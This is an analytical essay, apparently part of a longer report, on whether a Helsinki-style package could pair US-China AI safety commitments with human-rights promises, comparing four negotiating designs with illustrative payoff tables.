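The nearest published plan for a new Helsinki package concerns cyberspace, not AI. In *Towards a Holistic Approach for Internet Related Public Policy Making*, Kleinwächter (2018), a former board member of ICANN, which co-ordinates internet domain names, proposed a Conference on Security and Cooperation in Cyberspace that would end in a non-binding "Final Act". He sorted more than 600 internet policy issues, listed by a UN working group, into four baskets: cybersecurity, the digital economy, human rights and technology. He recalled that in 1972 a British foreign minister had insisted on linking the Helsinki baskets, saying that no eggs in the third would mean "no eggs in basket 1".

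Kleinwächter's version of the CSCE would cover the whole world, and companies, engineers and private groups would make commitments alongside governments. He thought one negotiation could never handle so many subjects, so existing bodies would continue their own talks and report to one another. But he did not say what China or Russia would get in return for accepting the human-rights basket, and the Helsinki agreement depended on such an exchange.

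Nobody appears to have worked out a Helsinki-type package for AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* sorts the agenda into "three baskets", none of which contains human rights. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* cites détente as a precedent, but its examples are the missile agreements of 1972, which included no promises on human rights. Discussions of a new Helsinki process, such as GZERO Media's *Can this Cold War agreement broker peace between Russia and the West?*, are mostly about the war in Ukraine. Anyone designing such a package for AI therefore has to work from the historical case.

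### Who wants what

Western governments could wait in 1974 because Moscow wanted a security agreement more than they did. On AI, both Washington and Beijing would gain from avoiding a catastrophe. Bessent wanted the new dialogue to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Chinese officials have expressed similar fears. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a warning that AI could turn into "a runaway wild horse". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

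A government that holds up an AI safety agreement to obtain something else puts its own citizens at risk. In the Helsinki negotiations, by contrast, another six months without a text on frontiers did almost no harm to Britain or Canada.

American and Chinese interests overlap least on the subject that a human-rights basket would cover. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024 and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk it tracked except privacy. The American documents predate Trump's return to office, so the overlap may since have shrunk. ISDP (2026), a Stockholm research institute, says China wants to speed up innovation while preserving political stability and "Party control" over the technology.

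Beijing wants things that other governments can withhold, most obviously advanced chips. When the Americans complained about "misuse" of AI in Geneva in 2024, they probably meant surveillance and human rights, among other things, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But as far as the public record shows, neither side offered to trade concessions on that complaint for concessions on China's complaint about chips.

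Beijing also wants other states to accept its political system. Its 2023 initiative opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems", and a mutual promise not to do this would be the closest equivalent to the frontier clause of 1975. Washington would also benefit, since it accuses China of using AI in covert influence campaigns. But the two governments would probably disagree about what counts as interference, as East and West did over Principle VI. Beijing might apply the term to an American chatbot that answers Chinese users' questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

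Many smaller states care more about getting AI than about controlling it. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN's Global Dialogue met in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). An economic basket would therefore matter more to many governments than Basket II did in 1975. WAICO, the Chinese-led organization, already caters to this demand. No major Western economy has joined it (Lingua Sinica, *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*), so a Western offer would have to compete with it.

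The Gulf monarchies want advanced chips but cannot make them, which gives the United States leverage over these authoritarian governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. It attached security and reporting requirements to the sales but announced no conditions on human rights.

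### What rights would add to a safety deal

The shared interest in safety makes linkage harder. Suppose, again with invented numbers as in the 1975 example, that a safety agreement is worth +6 each to Washington and Beijing. A broad promise on human rights, covering free speech and fair trials, is worth +5 to Washington and −15 to Beijing, which sees it as a threat to its rule.

Beijing loses only 5 from a narrower promise, limited to a few uses of AI. Washington gains 6 from it, slightly more than from the broad one, because outsiders could check it and Beijing would be more likely to keep it. If Washington relaxes chip controls, it loses 4 and Beijing gains 12.

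| Proposal (invented units) | Washington | Beijing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | +6 | +6 | Both accept |
| Safety and broad rights | +11 | −9 | Beijing refuses |
| Narrow rights alone | +6 | −5 | Beijing refuses |
| Narrow rights and chip access | +2 | +7 | Both accept |
| Safety, narrow rights and chip access | +8 | +13 | Both accept |

Beijing might reject a package of safety, broad rights and chip access even though both sides would gain from it, with a value of +7 to Washington and +3 to Beijing. Beijing would do better with safety alone, at +6, and would expect Washington to settle for that in the end. Washington also gets +6 from safety alone, so its threat to walk away would be hard to believe, because it would lose as much as Beijing.

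Washington could instead offer no chips and refuse to sign a safety agreement unless Beijing accepted the narrow promise. Accepting would still leave Beijing with a net gain of 1, so it might give in. Washington would get 12 if Beijing accepted and nothing if Beijing refused, compared with a guaranteed 6 from safety alone. Insisting therefore makes sense only if Washington thinks Beijing is more likely than not to accept.

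Exchanging the narrow promise for chips avoids this gamble, because the exchange benefits both sides even if they have already agreed on safety, so neither has to delay the safety agreement to get it. But Washington would have to be more than two-thirds confident that Beijing would keep its promise. If it thought the chance was only 50 per cent, the promise would be worth 3, less than the 4 it would lose by giving up the chips. Washington could release the chips in yearly instalments and stop if Beijing broke its promise, but that would resemble the annual waiver that Moscow refused in 1975.

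The numbers also depend on the subjects being independent, which they are not. Police can use the chips for surveillance, and a Chinese laboratory can use the same chips to train the kind of model that the safety agreement is meant to control. This is one reason to take Singer's rejection of "chips for safety" seriously, and trading chips for rights would have the same drawback. Chip access will also lose value to Beijing as Chinese companies learn to make better chips, and the exchange would fail if that value fell below 5.

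Tariff relief might be safer to offer. The US and China held their first AI dialogue of 2026 during trade talks, so the same officials could discuss both. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes using such talks to reach an agreement on AI safety, though not on human rights.

### Four designs

Negotiators could combine safety and human rights in at least four ways.

| Design | Who would plausibly sign | What is lost |
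|---|---|---|
| One full package | European and other democracies, and some states that want aid | China, and probably the United States |
| Safety agreement without rights | The United States, China and most states that develop AI | Any say over how governments use AI on their own citizens |
| Rights text limited to AI uses | Most states if the wording is loose, far fewer if outsiders can check it | Protection against repression that does not involve AI |
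| Parallel agreements with a shared review meeting | The United States and China on safety, a different group on rights | The rule that a state must accept both parts or neither |

Under the full package, the option closest to the Final Act, states would sign a single document with limits on dangerous models, notice of AI incidents, help for poorer countries and promises on human rights. Beijing would probably refuse it for the reasons in the example, and the Trump administration has opposed even the UN's yearly discussion. According to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. A regime without these two countries could not prevent a catastrophe, though it might influence other states by setting a good precedent.

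The most detailed safety-only design is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban the training of any model that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and would monitor training above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would allow states, as a last resort, to attack facilities developing superintelligence.

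Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not yet exist and that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the current trajectory creates more. A government that tracks every large group of chips and decides what researchers may study could use those powers for other purposes. At Helsinki, San Marino could block a clause, but under this plan an executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement.

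Even this plan depends on a promise to protect people who report violations, which belongs in a human-rights basket. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find secret research. A Chinese engineer who knew about a forbidden training run would be unlikely to report it if the police could arrest her for revealing state secrets. The American government could ask for this protection as part of verification, without mentioning the rest of China's human-rights record. If Beijing agreed, it would be accepting something like the sentence in Principle VII on the right of individuals to know and act upon their rights.

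A more modest safety agreement would have a better chance, but it might contain very little. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that Trump and Xi's September summit produced no formal agreement on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation, and considers even agreed "red lines" on cyberattacks or biological risks too much to hope for in the next phase of talks. Human-rights commitments could be attached to a safety agreement only if both sides wanted to finish one.

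A rights text limited to AI would work best if its promises were as practical as those on family visits in Basket III. Governments could promise to tell people when an automated system helped put them on a no-travel list, and to let them ask an official to review the decision. They could also promise not to use AI to track exiles living in other signatory states. China should find some of this acceptable, because its 2021 data-protection law already entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them.

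Chinese law, however, subordinates such rights to national security and "social stability", as the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse points out in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*. He describes how the authorities in Xinjiang have used cameras, phone software and DNA records to monitor a Muslim population of about twelve million, and how risk scores from these systems have led to detention. A text with a broad security exemption would not cover Xinjiang, and the Chinese government would be very unlikely to sign one without it. An AI text would also not help a dissident whom the police had caught without using AI. Principle VII of the Final Act was not limited to any technology, so Yuri Orlov's group could use it to protest against a rigged trial.

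Under the parallel design, governments would negotiate separate agreements on safety and rights, let each state decide which to join, and report on both at the same regular meeting. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a report from Cambridge's Bennett School, recommends co-operation domain by domain, which supports separating the subjects. The OSCE also has experience of separating them. By its account, all 57 of its states, including Russia, have accepted 16 non-binding measures to reduce the risk of conflict in cyberspace. They did so without negotiating a new human-rights text in exchange.

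China could join the safety agreement and ignore the other one. The shared meeting is supposed to reduce that problem by giving critics a set date and an audience. At Belgrade, governments had to listen to criticism of their records before anyone discussed their new proposals, and negotiators could write a similar rule for AI. The UN's Global Dialogue could not easily serve as this meeting, because the General Assembly has so far arranged only one more session, in May 2027.

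China would resist the rule, but it does accept some kinds of review. It takes part in the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question one another about human rights every few years, and Chinese officials last answered questions there in January 2024. The parallel design therefore seems the most likely of the four to include both China and some discussion of rights, but it would also give Western governments the least leverage over what China did afterward.

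### Beijing has studied the Soviet collapse

Chinese officials have spent more than three decades asking why the Soviet Communist Party lost power. David Shambaugh's *China's Communist Party* (2008) surveys their studies, which list many causes, including a stagnant economy, a rigid party and Gorbachev's reforms. Some Chinese analysts also blamed "peaceful evolution", their term for Western efforts to undermine communist rule through contact and ideas instead of force.

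Xi has particularly stressed ideology. In a January 2013 speech, published in 2019 by the party journal *Qiushi*, he said the Soviet party had allowed people to repudiate its history and its leaders until its local organizations hardly functioned and it had lost control of the army. In April 2013 the Chinese party's central office circulated a paper known as Document No. 9, which warned officials about seven dangerous trends, including the promotion of "universal values", civil society and Western ideas about journalism.

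Neither text mentions the Final Act, but a Chinese negotiator who took them seriously would closely examine any promise that citizens could quote against the party. In the 1975 example, the package failed once Moscow put the chance of effective pressure above one in three. Beijing would probably start with a higher estimate of that chance than Brezhnev did.

Chinese citizens have also invoked their government's international commitments against it. In December 2008, 303 of them published Charter 08, modelled on Charter 77, and reminded the government of the UN human-rights covenants it had signed. Police detained the writer Liu Xiaobo, one of the charter's main drafters, two days before it was published. A court sentenced him to eleven years in prison, and he died in custody in 2017.

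The same history could make a promise look less dangerous, because the Chinese authorities contained Charter 08. The KGB's confidence in its methods may have made the Final Act easier for Moscow to accept, and Beijing has more reason for confidence. China signed the UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1998, seven years after the Soviet Union dissolved, but has never ratified it. The Chinese leadership seems to have learned to sign general promises and avoid anything that lets outsiders or citizens enforce them. This is a strong objection to a full package, but a weaker one to a few narrow promises about AI.

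### The cost of delay

Linkage could also delay safety measures that both sides need soon. The Brookings roadmap warned that if American officials used the dialogue to condemn Chinese surveillance, "however justified", they would push the talks into "a cul-de-sac". It gave a similar warning about Chinese complaints over chip controls. The talks are fragile even without such disputes. After the 2024 session, Washington and Beijing did not talk directly about AI safety for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

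Six years passed between the Budapest Appeal and the signing in Helsinki. The UN's scientific panel reported in 2026 that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, ten doublings in six years would make the tasks about a thousand times larger. A safety text that took six years to agree would apply to systems very different from those its drafters had in mind.

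The comparison exaggerates the delay somewhat, because diplomats spent less than three of the six years negotiating. The security half of the Final Act also took effect quickly. In January 1976, less than six months after the signing, Moscow gave notice of a large military exercise in the Caucasus. Under the parallel design, governments could likewise start an incident channel at once and negotiate human rights commitments more slowly.

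They would also have to protect the channel from later quarrels. If Western governments broke off talks after a crackdown in Hong Kong, as they did in Madrid over martial law in Poland, suspending a conference would do little harm, but suspending an incident channel could be disastrous. Even a government that cares a great deal about human rights would therefore do better not to link them to the channel.

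Delay is a more serious problem for the rights half. The Helsinki promises did little to restrain communist governments for about ten years, and they began to matter when a new leader had his own reasons to keep them. Supporters of an AI package could argue that a slow process should start early. But if AI makes it much easier to watch and control a population, a government could use those ten years to prevent any such opening.

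### Monitors under surveillance

The KGB needed years of searches and arrests to stop Orlov's group. A modern police force can follow phones, faces and payments automatically, and may identify a new group before it publishes anything. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy organization in New York, says Chinese critics of AI surveillance have faced censorship and reprisals (HRF (2026)).

An authoritarian state can take part in a human-rights review while preventing a citizen from attending, as China did in 2013. The activist Cao Shunli had campaigned for Chinese citizens to have a part in the report that their government submitted to the UN's periodic review. That September, a month before the review, police detained her at Beijing airport as she was leaving for Geneva. She fell seriously ill in custody and died the following March.

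Outsiders can do more of the monitoring than they could in 1976, because surveillance systems leave evidence. Police departments publish tenders for cameras and software, and employees leak files. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police used in Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for such things as using too much electricity. Anyone can also download an openly released Chinese model and test which political questions it will not answer.

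This evidence helps most with a narrow text on AI. An analyst in London can find out that a city has bought facial-recognition software, but will have more trouble learning whom the police arrested with it and what happened to them. The Moscow group learned such things from the victims and their families. To get similar information, signatories would need to give people a safe way to send complaints abroad, and Beijing would probably object to that more than to any limit on software.

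### Who would press for rights

A package also needs governments willing to insist on its human-rights half. The American government skipped the UN's review of its human-rights record in November 2025, and it has asked for nothing on human rights in its AI talks with China, as far as the two governments' public statements show. The European Union has written the strictest AI law of any large market but postponed the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months. Risse says the law still lets police and border officials use AI in ways that seriously endanger human rights. A Chinese diplomat could point to all this, as Soviet delegates at Belgrade pointed to racial discrimination in the United States.

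In the 1970s, the nine European Community governments pressed for Basket III without much encouragement from Kissinger, and American indifference did not prevent agreement. European governments could try the same with AI, perhaps joined by Canada, Japan, South Korea and Brazil. Franklin (2026) sees an opening for them in the rift between Europe and Washington over Greenland.

European governments are in a weaker position today than the Nine (the European Community's members) were at Helsinki. Moscow needed the Nine's consent because it wanted Europe's borders confirmed and because the conference's rules required it. Beijing can agree with Washington on a channel for handling AI incidents without France's consent, because no rule lets France block it. The EU also has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational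 Advanced AI Development* (2025). Risse thinks human-rights rules need a government that is committed to rights, can enforce the rules and controls the technology, and he finds that the EU lacks that control.

Middle powers control some things that China needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other essential equipment and memory. Washington alone could allow sales of finished American chips, but China also wants to make its own chips, which would require Dutch export licences. The Dutch government could in theory ask for a promise on surveillance in return.

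Europe would be reluctant to act without Washington. In June 2026, four months after Franklin wrote about the rift, the Netherlands, Germany and the EU all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and rare minerals. It then had 24 signatories. European governments may therefore follow Washington on chips even when they disagree with it about Greenland.

The Paris Peace Forum wants middle powers to pool their computing power, researchers and data to build competitive models of their own. They would then have something to offer smaller authoritarian states, which have fewer alternatives than China does. For example, European governments could offer computing time and training to Vietnam, which joined WAICO in July 2026. In return, Vietnam would publish rules on how its police use facial recognition and report each year on whether the police follow them. Vietnam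 might prefer Chinese help without such conditions. If so, Europe could withhold its offer, because no safety agreement would depend on Vietnam accepting it.
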